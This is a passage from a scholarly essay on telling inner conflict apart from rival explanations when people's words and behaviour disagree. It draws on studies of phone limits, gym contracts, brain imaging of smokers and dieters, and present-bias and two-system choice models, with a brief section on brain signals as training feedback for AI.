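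Participants' ignorance of their own habits explains little of this. Those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. But the surveys also guided participants to set limits that matched the use they had described as ideal. Before the experiment, only 23% had said they were moderately or very interested in limits. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the researchers say that offering the limits without this guidance would probably have had less effect.

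The best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, is a model's estimate. In the first three weeks, access to limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day, or 16% of the 153 minutes participants averaged before the experiment. The model reaches 31% by adding the effect of habit.

To estimate habit, Allcott and colleagues paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. Using less at one time evidently made people use less later, because after the payments stopped, they still used social media 19 minutes a day less than the others for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

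In the model, then, giving in to temptation today also increases use in the future. If h is the extra use that habit eventually adds for each minute of steady use, then

long-run effect = immediate effect / (1 − h).

The researchers' main estimates imply that h is about 0.49. Dividing 24 minutes by 1 − h, or 0.51, gives about 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. If h were zero, the result would be 24 minutes, so half of the headline figure depends on habit, which the experiment measured imprecisely. The model's estimate of the effect of accumulated past use on present use is 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.31.

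One result also fits the model badly. If limits gradually weaken a habit, their effect should grow over time, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that participants' motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

The 31% figure could be too low because the main calculation assumes that the limits removed all self-control problems, although people often granted themselves extra time. Most of the paper's alternative estimates are higher. But the calculation also assumes that use fell only because the limits reduced temptation, so the true figure would be lower if some participants used their phones less because the surveys encouraged them to.

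We can also infer little about any one person from an average. In the policy brief, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use in 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes in 13%. The brief also describes delays that may help to separate temptation from a change of mind. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. A user who still wants more time after 20 minutes is more likely to have a considered reason than one who loses interest while she waits. The researchers have not yet published their full analysis of these delays.

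### A contract in the opposite direction

The strongest evidence against reading commitment contracts as a sign of conflict comes from a study by Carrera and colleagues of 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest. They offered each member a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so choosing it looks like a way of forcing oneself to exercise. Nevertheless, 49% of the members chose it.

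The researchers also offered the reverse, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member came 11 times or fewer. A person who wants to exercise more but doubts her resolve has no reason to accept this contract for fewer visits. If she does, something other than that doubt has influenced her. Because both contracts have the same form and payment and come from the same researchers, the same influence may explain why she accepted the contract for more visits.

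The researchers made similar pairs of offers to 849 of the members with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

| Threshold (visits in four weeks) | Chose contract for more visits | Chose contract for fewer visits | Chose "fewer" among those who chose "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Some members may sincerely have wanted to spend less time at the gym, but that cannot explain why about 21% of all participants chose both contracts at the same threshold of 12 visits. People who accepted one contract were also more likely than average to accept the other. If members had used the contracts to control themselves, those who accepted one should have been less likely to accept the other.

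Carelessness does not explain these choices either. Only 3.5% of participants failed an attention check, and excluding those who seemed inattentive or confused lowered take-up of the "fewer" contracts from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to attend frequently thought they would probably meet the terms of the "more" contract and probably not those of the "fewer" one, so they evidently understood the difference.

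Carrera and colleagues propose that people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, feel pressure to accept, or like saying yes to offers. When few people want a contract, such errors add more takers than they remove, even if people who want it and people who don't are equally likely to choose wrongly. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Then 14% will accept it, and about two-thirds of those who accept will not want it.

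In a second test, the researchers showed a random half of participants a graph of their own past visits. In later rounds, they also asked these members to estimate their past average and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This fuller version reduced take-up of the "more" contracts by 8 percentage points, from 52% among those who received no information. If people took contracts because they recognised their weak resolve, the information should have increased take-up. Members probably became less confident of reaching the target, and someone who expects to miss it would expect to lose $80 under the contract without changing her behaviour much.

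Even so, the study contains good evidence that members, as a group, wanted to exercise more than they expected to. The researchers asked what members would pay for a reward of a fixed sum per visit. Someone who expects to come about 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she presumably also values the push to come more often. On average, members were willing to pay $1.20 more than this benchmark for each extra dollar, or $1.78 for each additional visit they expected the reward to produce. The fuller information raised this premium by $1.36, so members who understood themselves better wanted more help to exercise, even though they were less interested in this particular contract.

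The premium is a better measure for a group because people can err in either direction, so their errors tend to cancel out in an average. It is a poor measure of an individual, since a third of the estimates were negative and estimates for the same person at different reward levels correlated at only 0.17.

Contracts are no better at identifying which people are in conflict. More than half of those who chose a "more" contract did not choose its opposite, but they did not have the reliably higher premiums that would be expected if they were the people in conflict. The contract also changed behaviour about as much in people who had not wanted it (4.04 extra visits) as in those who had (3.51), so an increase in visits does not show who needed it. The contract for 12 visits left those who chose it an estimated $18.69 worse off on average, judged by their long-run preferences.

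Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why these concerns apply less to their study. Their participants kept limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting an unfamiliar contract once. Participants who set stricter limits also tended to show other signs of self-control problems, such as wanting to use their phones less. The amount participants would pay for the bonus, a measure similar to the gym study's premium, implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did.

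These are good reasons, and the first has some independent support. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers whose choice of contracts became related to their self-control problems only after repeated experience. But people may also keep a limit out of inertia, and the phone experiment had no equivalent of the contract for fewer visits. The experiment is convincing evidence that many people will accept and keep restrictions on their phone use, but it is less conclusive about how many would have sought them out.

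The gym results also have limits. The members were unusually well educated, the money came from the researchers, and most participants faced each choice only once. People might make fewer mistakes with a familiar contract, or when they stake their own savings, as people in the study of smokers did.

A researcher shouldn't pay Ana to smoke more, but could offer her opposite contracts about something harmless, such as one to watch more television and one to watch less. If Ana accepts both, her acceptance of a contract to smoke less is weak evidence of conflict. If she refuses both but stakes her own money on quitting smoking, the evidence is much stronger.

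The table gives a test for each rival explanation, with the result that would support the rival over conflict.

| Rival explanation | Distinguishing test | Telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Socially desirable answers | Make answers private, or attach a cost to them | Ana's answers become more favourable to smoking, and her smoking stays the same |
| Different occasions or settings | Measure both channels in each setting | Her words and behaviour agree within every setting |
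| Missing information | Give her the facts and measure again | The disagreement shrinks |
| A change of mind | Ask before, during and after the act | Her answer changes once, to match her behaviour, and stays changed |
| Typical against best performance | Record what she does over many ordinary days | Her everyday behaviour matches her self-report, and only the test session differs |
| A general attitude against one act | Ask about the same cigarette, including whether she resisted and regretted it | She approved of smoking that one, did not resist and has no regrets |
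| Accepting a contract through error or politeness | Offer a contract in the opposite direction | She accepts both |

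## What brain measurements can add to the diagnosis

None of these tests needs a brain scanner. Ana's brain measure is much closer to her behaviour than to her self-report, but researchers validated that measure against behaviour, so the two scores are not independent evidence against what she says.

A scan might still predict what Ana will do, reveal a motive she doesn't report, or detect the conflict itself. Each use needs its own evidence, and so far the evidence is strongest for prediction.

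### Predicting behaviour

*Neural Activity During Health Messaging Predicts Reductions in Smoking* (Falk, Berkman, Whalen and Lieberman, 2011) reports a study of 28 smokers who were trying to quit. The researchers scanned the smokers' brains during adverts meant to help them quit, and measured activity in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex chosen in advance. A month later they tested the smokers' breath for carbon monoxide, which shows recent smoking whatever a person claims. The more active the region had been during the adverts, the more carbon monoxide had fallen.

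Self-reports of intention, confidence in quitting and how well people related to the adverts explained 15% of the variance in this change. Adding brain activity raised the figure to 35%. In a sample this small, any extra predictor improves the fit somewhat by chance. If the model contained three self-report scores and one brain score, the standard correction for this lowers the figures to about 4% and 24%, so most of the improvement remains.

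Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, then tested whether scans of the same smokers predicted which whole advertising campaigns brought the most calls to quitlines, the telephone services that help people stop smoking. Activity in the medial prefrontal region predicted the public's response, but the smokers' own judgements of the adverts did not. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*, the smokers disliked the campaign that produced the strongest brain response. Calls rose to between 2.8 and 32 times their level in a control month, depending on the campaign. However, there were only three campaigns, so a random guess would rank them correctly one time in six.

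Self-report is not always such a poor predictor. The Society for Neuroscience's *Brain Imaging Predicts Response to Public Health Campaign* (2019) describes a later study by Bruce Doré, Falk and colleagues. The images that smokers said made them want to quit also drew more clicks in an email campaign for New York's quitline.

The most detailed comparison of brain activity and self-report concerns EX, a national campaign that showed smokers animated banners on websites. Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, scanned 42 smokers while they watched the banners and had 44 other smokers rate them online. They compared both sets of results with the share of viewers who clicked on each banner, using records of more than 135 million viewings.

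The researchers measured how closely the brain's overall response to a banner, rather than activity in single regions, resembled "signature maps", patterns that earlier studies had linked to negative emotion, positive emotion or vivid imagination. The table shows how much of the variation in clicks each measure explained across 22 banners. The figures for the brain alone are the squares of the published correlations.

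| Reaction to the banner | Brain alone | Survey alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 44% | 33% | 45% |
| Vividness | 28% | 65% | 73% |
| Positive emotion | 14% | 16% | 23% |

The best single predictor of clicks was a survey question about how vividly a banner made people imagine reasons *not* to quit. Banners that did so more vividly got fewer clicks. Activity in the vmPFC, the lower part of the area that had predicted quitline calls, had almost no correlation with clicks (−0.05). Combining brain activity with survey answers gave the best predictions, but the improvement over the survey alone was statistically reliable only for vividness.

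Clicking on a banner also doesn't mean that someone will quit smoking, and these results are averages over people. They can help a health agency choose a banner, but they can't show whether Ana will stop smoking.

Studies that try to predict which individuals will relapse have given inconsistent results. Rabat, Chanraud and colleagues (2021), in *Precision Preventive Medicine of Relapse in Smoking Cessation*, reviewed 24 of them and found their treatments and definitions of abstinence too varied for a meta-analysis. In one study of health messages, which used personally tailored advice, smokers who later relapsed had shown less medial prefrontal activity than those who stayed off cigarettes. In another, which used graphic warning labels, those who relapsed had shown more vmPFC activity. Nobody could apply either result to Ana without knowing which case hers resembled.

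Responses to pictures of cigarettes were no more consistent. In one study, future relapsers responded more strongly than abstainers in the insula, the prefrontal cortex and several other areas. In two others, they responded less strongly in the ventral striatum. These studies give only mixed support to the assumption that a smoker who responds strongly to cigarettes is bound to relapse.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor guide to values

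Even if better studies removed these inconsistencies and researchers could use a scan to predict exactly how much Ana will smoke next month, the scan would not show whether she values smoking. Similarly, a measure of craving could not distinguish Frankfurt's willing addict from his unwilling one.

Many good predictors of behaviour have little to do with values. Rabat and colleagues note that clinicians mainly predict relapse from the number of cigarettes a person smokes each day and a questionnaire on dependence. We can conclude that someone who smokes thirty a day will find it harder to stop than someone who smokes ten, but not that she cares less about her health.

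Judging brain measurements and self-report by how well they predict behaviour also favours whichever one measures the motive a person acts on. By this standard, Ana's statement that she is against smoking counts as a mistake every time she lights a cigarette. But if she is akratic, her statement is true, and an observer should expect her to smoke anyway.

Words and actions may depend on partly different brain processes. Cooper, Garcia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time-evolving dynamics in brain networks forecast responses to health messaging* that the vmPFC activity that predicts behaviour change is often uncorrelated with people's stated intentions. They scanned 45 smokers viewing anti-smoking images and followed them up about a month later.

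Cooper and colleagues measured how brain regions formed and re-formed groups with synchronised activity. Intention to quit grew most in smokers for whom regions of two large networks had stayed together less consistently. Smoking fell most in those whose vmPFC had switched groups more often. The study was small and relied on participants' own cigarette counts. But if the result holds, researchers who want to use a brain measure have to decide first whether it should track intentions or smoking.

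Prediction is enough for some purposes, such as timing brain stimulation to interrupt a craving. The brain measurement doesn't have to show whether the patient wants to resist the craving, because she has already asked doctors to treat it.

### Wanting without liking

A scan would be more informative if it could reveal a motive that Ana does not report. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, give the best-known reason to expect such motives. They distinguish "wanting" from "liking". In their sense, liking is the pleasure a reward gives, and wanting is the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, exerts on attention and action. A person can want something in this sense without consciously wishing for it or expecting to enjoy it.

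Experiments on animals show clearly that wanting and liking can change independently. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking without relying on self-report. In an experiment published in 1989, Berridge, Robinson and Isabel Venier destroyed most of the nerve fibres that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they showed as much apparent pleasure as before when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with a mutation that leaves them with extra dopamine pursue a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice, but do not seem to enjoy it more.

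Robinson and Berridge used this to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive, so reminders of the drug trigger more and more wanting while the pleasure stays the same or declines. Ana could then truthfully say she barely enjoys cigarettes any more and still feel drawn to every packet she sees.

The evidence in people is less direct. Some patients with Parkinson's disease take their dopamine medication compulsively. Andrew Evans and colleagues found in 2006 that the medication released unusually large amounts of dopamine in these patients' ventral striatum. The amount released rose with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it. This fits the theory well, although the study was small and the patients were far from typical.

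However, dopamine may affect liking as well as wanting in people, at least with an abstract reward like music. Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo on different days. The first drug increased both the pleasure people took in music and their motivation to hear it, and the second reduced both.

Wanting and liking are also harder to measure separately in people. Adults control their facial expressions, so researchers usually ask them how much they want something, and many people answer by imagining how much they would enjoy it. Their wanting and liking scores will then agree even if the underlying processes differ. The distinction between wanting and liking is well established in rodents and plausible in addiction, but researchers do not yet know how often the two diverge in ordinary human choices.

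A standard brain scan cannot measure wanting directly, because fMRI does not measure dopamine and activity in the ventral striatum can reflect salience as well as wanting. Even a perfect measure of wanting would not show whether the person endorses what they want, since someone can be drawn to a cigarette, enjoy it and still disapprove of smoking it.

### Fear in the body and fear in words

An experiment on fear shows how much a bodily measure can change without a change in what the person reports. In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (2018), Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues recruited people who were afraid of at least two kinds of animal, such as snakes and spiders. They used brain scans of other people to estimate the pattern of activity each participant's visual areas would show at the sight of a feared animal.

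The participants then lay in a scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, using any mental effort they liked. A bigger disc earned them more money. They did not know that the disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for one of the two animals. The training paired that pattern with reward without showing them the animal. Neither the participants nor the experimenters who dealt with them knew which animal was the target.

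After the training, the participants sweated less at pictures of the target animal, and their amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, reacted less strongly. But they did not report being significantly less afraid.

Before the experiment, physiological measures and the participants' own reports both indicated that they were afraid of spiders. Afterwards, the physiological measures suggested that their fear had faded, but their reports did not. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine have argued that the brain's defensive reactions and the conscious feeling of fear depend on different systems. If so, the participants' defensive reactions could have weakened while the feeling remained. Alternatively, reported fear may have fallen by too little for a small study to detect, or participants may have kept describing themselves as afraid of spiders because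 they always had.

Either way, sweating and amygdala activity are not a truer version of what people say about their fear. Hidden motives call for the same caution. If Ana's brain response suggests a desire that she denies and has never acted on, the researcher has no report or choice to check it against. Testing a prediction would help. For example, if the signal indicates an unreported craving in someone who has just quit, she should be more likely than others to relapse, or to recognise the craving when it later becomes stronger.

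### Looking for the conflict itself

The most influential attempt to see a conflict in the brain is a 2009 experiment on dieters by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel. In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in detail and report repeating it as closely as they could, following a plan they had registered in advance.

In both studies, participants in a scanner rated 50 foods for health and for taste. They then saw each food again and chose between it and a reference food that they had usually rated neutral on both scales. They had to eat what they had chosen on one randomly selected trial, so their choices had real consequences. Some trials required self-control, which meant refusing a food that was tasty but unhealthy or accepting one that was healthy but unappealing.

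Hare and colleagues compared 19 people who mostly exercised self-control with 18 who mostly did not. vmPFC activity rose with both how healthy and how tasty the food was in the first group, but only with how tasty it was in the second. When people controlled themselves, there was more activity in an area they identified as the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), towards the side of the front of the brain. Hare and colleagues concluded that the dlPFC adjusts the value signal in the vmPFC so that long-term goals count.

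If that were right, a scan might show both sides of a conflict at once: a value signal for the cake and activity in a second region counteracting it. Other researchers had cited the study more than 2,000 times before its first direct replication.

Scholz and colleagues tested 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original definition of a self-controller, so the researchers used a looser definition they had also registered in advance, which required self-control in at least half of the trials that called for it. Fifteen people qualified. Those 15 accepted 19% of the tasty but unhealthy foods, while the other 65 accepted 73%.

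vmPFC activity again tracked value, rising with how much people wanted to eat a food in both self-controllers and others. It also rose with the food's healthiness among self-controllers, just passing the 5% significance threshold, but this effect was not significant among the others. The difference between the two groups was not itself significant (p = 0.09), and the original study had not tested it. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be about the same size in both.

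The findings on taste are less clear. According to the abstract, the self-controllers' vmPFC activity tracked taste as well as health, but the results section reports no reliable link with taste in that group. With a sample of 15 people, it is safest to treat the question as unresolved.

During successful self-control, self-controllers showed weaker dlPFC activity than the others, although stronger activity was expected. This difference disappeared under a stricter statistical test. The area in the original study may not have been the dlPFC, since Scholz and colleagues say its coordinates are more probably in the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus.

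They could reproduce the original pattern with the original method, but they also showed why this proves little. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels. For each participant, the method searches the region for the voxel with the biggest difference between successful and failed self-control, and then tests whether these chosen voxels show a difference. They nearly always will. If a region had 100 voxels containing nothing but independent noise, the highest would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above zero. (Neighbouring voxels share noise, so the real bias is smaller.)

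Scholz and colleagues ran the same procedure on white matter, the brain's wiring, which should not distinguish successful from failed self-control. They found the same apparent effect. The effect disappeared when they averaged over the whole dlPFC instead.

Evidence for communication between the two regions was mixed. The researchers did not find the expected link among the 15 self-controllers, but found it when they included all 59 participants who had shown any self-control. A larger group makes a weak effect easier to detect, but the result also suggests that the link, if real, is not limited to people who are good at controlling themselves.

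Other work on the dlPFC is just as divided. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson, 2021) reviews studies in which the dlPFC seems to change the vmPFC's value signal and others in which the vmPFC signal resists change while the dlPFC carries a separate one. In the paper's experiment, 50 people chose foods while instructed to think about health, suppress their cravings or respond naturally. The more strongly a person's dlPFC activity reflected these goals, the less their liking for the foods had changed afterwards.

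This result suggests that someone may be able to act on a goal while their old preference stays unchanged. However, the experimenters supplied the goals, so the result is more directly about following instructions than about conflict over one's own values.

Even if the original finding had been replicated, it would have been little help with Ana, because it concerned people who succeed in resisting temptation. Someone who gives in to a cigarette would show little dlPFC activity whether or not she objected to it. The vmPFC signal is the best supported, but the vmPFC appears to combine the considerations for and against an option into one overall value, so its signal could hide a conflict just as a composite score does.

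The food experiment suggests a way round this. Researchers can show a person many foods and relate her brain activity to health and taste separately to estimate how much weight she gives each. They could do the same with cigarettes that differ in flavour and in how harmful the smoker believes they are. A strong weight on both would be better evidence that two opposed considerations move her than any single response to a picture of a cigarette. Estimating these weights for one person would take long sessions because individual brain scores are so unreliable.

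### Reverse inference

Most of these interpretations involve a step that neuroscientists call reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a region that a person is in a particular mental state. Experiments usually establish the opposite, that people in a certain state show activity in a certain region. If M is the mental state and A the activity, then

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)].

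The inference is strong only if the region is rarely active in other states, but most regions of the prefrontal cortex are active in many of them.

In 2006, Russell Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a brain region known for its role in language, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of imaging experiments, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. If someone initially thought a task was equally likely to involve language or not, seeing activity in Broca's area should raise their estimate of the probability that it did from 50% to only 69%.

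A marker of inner conflict with the same specificity would be modestly useful. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a disagreement between channels raised the probability of conflict from 0.20 to 0.47. Finding the marker as well would raise it to 0.66, if the marker were independent of the other evidence.

Reverse inference from dlPFC activity can mislead badly. In *How Does the Implicit Awareness of Consumers Influence the Effectiveness*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured dlPFC activity in 30 students who watched Chinese public service adverts for fruit and milk from poor regions. Products whose adverts produced more activity sold better, and the team concluded that dlPFC activity indicates how appealing an advert is. They ranked only ten adverts and did not test the result on new people.

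Suppose Ana's dlPFC becomes active when she sees a cigarette. This could mean that she is restraining herself, as Hare and colleagues' interpretation implies, or that she finds the cigarette attractive, as Fu and colleagues' implies. Neither study provides strong enough evidence to choose between these interpretations, and the activity might equally reflect remembering the instructions.

Prediction alone avoids the problem, because a forecast of who will quit smoking can be accurate without anyone knowing what the brain signal means. The problem returns when someone explains the forecast, for example by saying that medial prefrontal activity shows that a message matters personally to the smoker. It is more serious for hidden motives and inner conflict, because identifying them requires interpreting the signal.

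Signature maps are a partial remedy. Researchers fit them to predict a particular state and then test them on new data, so they know how often the pattern occurs with and without that state. But a map fitted to unpleasant photographs may work less well for a website banner. In the EX study, scores from the map for positive emotion correlated at only 0.29 with other smokers' ratings of how positive each banner made them feel, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

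### Brain signals as feedback for training AI systems

Engineers have begun to use such signals to train machines, hoping to learn what people want without asking them. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. When a person sees something go wrong, the EEG trace changes within a fraction of a second, a change called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a program that converts these potentials into rewards for a simulated robot arm. The arm learned to move objects around obstacles about as well as arms trained with carefully designed rewards.

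*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) took a first step using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Sensors recorded from people's prefrontal cortex while they watched or guided a program, and the study related these recordings to how well the program was doing. The light does not reach the vmPFC, as Fu and colleagues point out, so this kind of feedback leaves out the region that most plausibly tracks value.

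Both projects mainly tested how well the machine performed a task with a known right answer, rather than whether the signal matched what participants said they wanted. That is reasonable for moving objects around obstacles, where everyone agrees on what counts as an error. It would not be enough for a program that decides whether to remind Ana to buy cigarettes, because an error-related potential might show that the reminder surprised her, but not whether she objected to it.

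Developers could compare the decoded signal with what participants say by interrupting them at random moments and asking whether they would have wanted the machine to act differently. If developers then discarded every mismatch as a decoding error, they would train the machine only on moments when participants had no inner conflict.

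## Choice models with more than one source of motivation

Statistical models that preserve a disagreement between channels describe only how far apart a person's scores are, while choice models try to explain how one person could produce both. Some choice models give the person two sources of motivation, and others give her one set of aims whose weights depend on when she chooses. Either kind can describe a smoker who says she would rather abstain and then lights a cigarette. Anyone who uses such a model to estimate her values must also decide which of her motives counts, and modellers often build this decision into their definitions without arguing for it.

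### Present bias

Economists usually explain this smoker's behaviour by how she weighs the present against the future. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. If each day of delay reduces the value by the same percentage, bringing two outcomes a month closer multiplies both values by the same number, so a person will never reverse a plan just because time has passed.

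People who discount future rewards non-exponentially can reverse their plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simple model of such reversals. It reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate, in addition to ordinary discounting. If u is the benefit minus the cost in each period, the value of a plan is

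u(now) + β × [δ × u(one period later) + δ² × u(two periods later) + …].

Here δ measures ordinary patience, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures present bias. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

Suppose smoking a cigarette gives a smoker an immediate benefit of 10 and a later cost of 14, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. When the cigarette is in her hand, she discounts only the cost, so smoking is worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = +1.6, and she smokes. A day earlier, both the benefit and the cost are in the future, so she discounts both. Smoking is then worth 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4, and she would decide against it.

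With this benefit and this β, she reverses her decision only if the cost is between 10 and about 16.7. If the cost were 8, she would plan to smoke and then do so. So Ben, whose words and behaviour agree, might be as present-biased as Ana but put a lower cost on smoking. The smoker's two choices also aren't enough to identify her β, since any value below about 0.71 would produce them.

Economists call a present-biased person sophisticated if she foresees that her preferences will reverse and naive if she doesn't. A sophisticated smoker would pay up to 2.4 today to keep tomorrow's cigarette out of reach. A naive smoker has the same conflict but would pay nothing, because she expects to abstain anyway.

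In this model, the smoker rates the benefits and drawbacks of a cigarette the same at both times, and only the weights she gives them change. While she smokes, she judges that smoking is worth it, so she is not akratic in the strict sense, and neither is the smoker who resolves every morning to quit. The model also fits poorly with ego-dystonic urges, such as those of the mother who found her hand-washing a burden even as she felt driven to do it.

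The formula does not determine which of the smoker's two judgements is right, so economists add a criterion. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes two common ones. The long-run criterion leaves out β, so it values the cigarette at 10 − 14 = −4 and ranks abstaining higher. The multi-self Pareto criterion treats the person at each moment as a separate self and counts a change as an improvement only if no self loses by it. It does not rank smoking against abstaining, because the two selves disagree.

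### An impulsive system and a forward-looking one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a conflict in which both sides are active at once. The paper is about online platforms, but it introduces the problem with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who assumes that people want whatever they eat will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

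In the model, a user views a series of items, such as posts or videos. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user automatically goes on to the next one. If it doesn't, the forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the platform in the first place. The result depends on four numbers:

- p, the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness
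- q, the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested
- v, the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts
- W, the value of what the user could have done instead of viewing an item.

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once system 2 has had enough, the user still cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs him W, because he gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the phases gives

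session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so both quantities are zero. The table shows the results for q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Utility | Does he open the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
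| 0.8 | 0 (9 if he opened it) | 0 (−1.5 if he opened it) | No |

As p rises, the user views more content but enjoys it less, and he quits altogether once p passes about 0.71. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are longest exactly where utility reaches zero. A company that judges its content by session length could therefore think it was pleasing its users more and more until they suddenly left.

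The company cannot avoid this mistake by studying session lengths more carefully. Suppose the average session grows from five items to six. If p has risen from 0 to 0.5, utility has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5. But if p is still 0 and q has risen from 0.8 to 0.83, utility has risen to 3.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since what appeals to system 1 may also be worth more to system 2. If v = 1.5 + p, the user's utility is highest, at about 4, when p is 0.55 and he views about six items. Sessions are longest, at about twelve items, when p is 0.87, but his utility is then zero.

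Longer sessions can also make a user worse off when he has no inner conflict. With p at zero, raising q to 0.9 and lowering v to 1.2 doubles the session to ten items but reduces utility from 2.5 to 2. This might happen if a site replaced one good instructional video with a long series of mediocre ones.

To find out which case applies, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much they want to view and comparing the answers with what they do. In the model, a user wants to view 1/(1 − q) items and views p/(1 − p) more than that. If he wants to view five and views six, the excess is one item and p is 0.5. This calculation measures the conflict by the disagreement between self-report and behaviour. An average of the two, 5.5 items, would describe neither what he wants nor what he does. The estimate of p depends on the accuracy of his answer.

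Users' behaviour can also indicate whether content is moreish. If many leave as soon as the platform suggests a break, it probably is, because the break gives system 2 a chance to decide. Longer sessions combined with fewer people opening the platform are another sign.

The model leaves out habit, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness does not explain everything about addiction. The omission is serious for cigarettes and perhaps for phones too, since habit accounted for half of the social media use attributed to self-control problems in the field estimate.

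Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat system 2's as the "actual" ones, so their measure of utility leaves out whatever system 1 gets from an item. If a researcher decided that each item in the second phase gave the user a pleasure worth 1.2, a visit at p = 0.8 would be worth 3.3 instead of −1.5, although the items viewed would be the same. No one could tell from a record of what the user viewed which calculation was right, and philosophers dispute whether the preferences of a person's reflective side should count as the actual ones.

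Neither this model nor present bias quite describes Sam, who intentionally drank the wine while judging that it would be better not to. A present-biased drinker would judge at that moment that the wine was worth it. In the two-system model, the user can carry on despite a contrary judgement from system 2, but he does so automatically, so it is doubtful that he acts intentionally.

### Ranking options without choosing a side

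Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to judge what is better for a person without deciding which of her motives is the real one. On their account, x is better for her than y only if she never chooses y when x is available, in which case x is "unambiguously chosen" over y. They treat the time of the choice as an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect what she chooses but should not affect how an outsider evaluates the options.

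The smoker in the earlier example would choose to abstain if she decided a day in advance, but she chooses to smoke when the cigarette is in her hand. Both options are available each time. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the two are unranked.

This does not mean that she is indifferent. If she were, a small bonus for abstaining would make her abstain every time. But if someone offers her a bonus worth 0.5, paid on the spot, she still prefers smoking, worth 1.6, when the cigarette is in her hand. Smoking and abstaining therefore remain unranked. Unlike a single reward near zero, an incomplete ranking can represent a choice that a small bonus does not settle.

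The ranking can still be informative about other options. Suppose she could also have a stale cigarette, with a benefit of 6 and the same cost of 14. It is worth −2.4 to her in the moment and −4.8 in advance. She would never take it in a single choice among the three options, so both abstaining and the fresh cigarette rank above it.

Even this modest conclusion can fail when she decides in stages. She could have a fresh cigarette at a party, but she might stay at home with a stale one because she knows she would end up smoking a whole packet at the party. She would then have chosen the stale cigarette although a fresh one was, in a sense, available.

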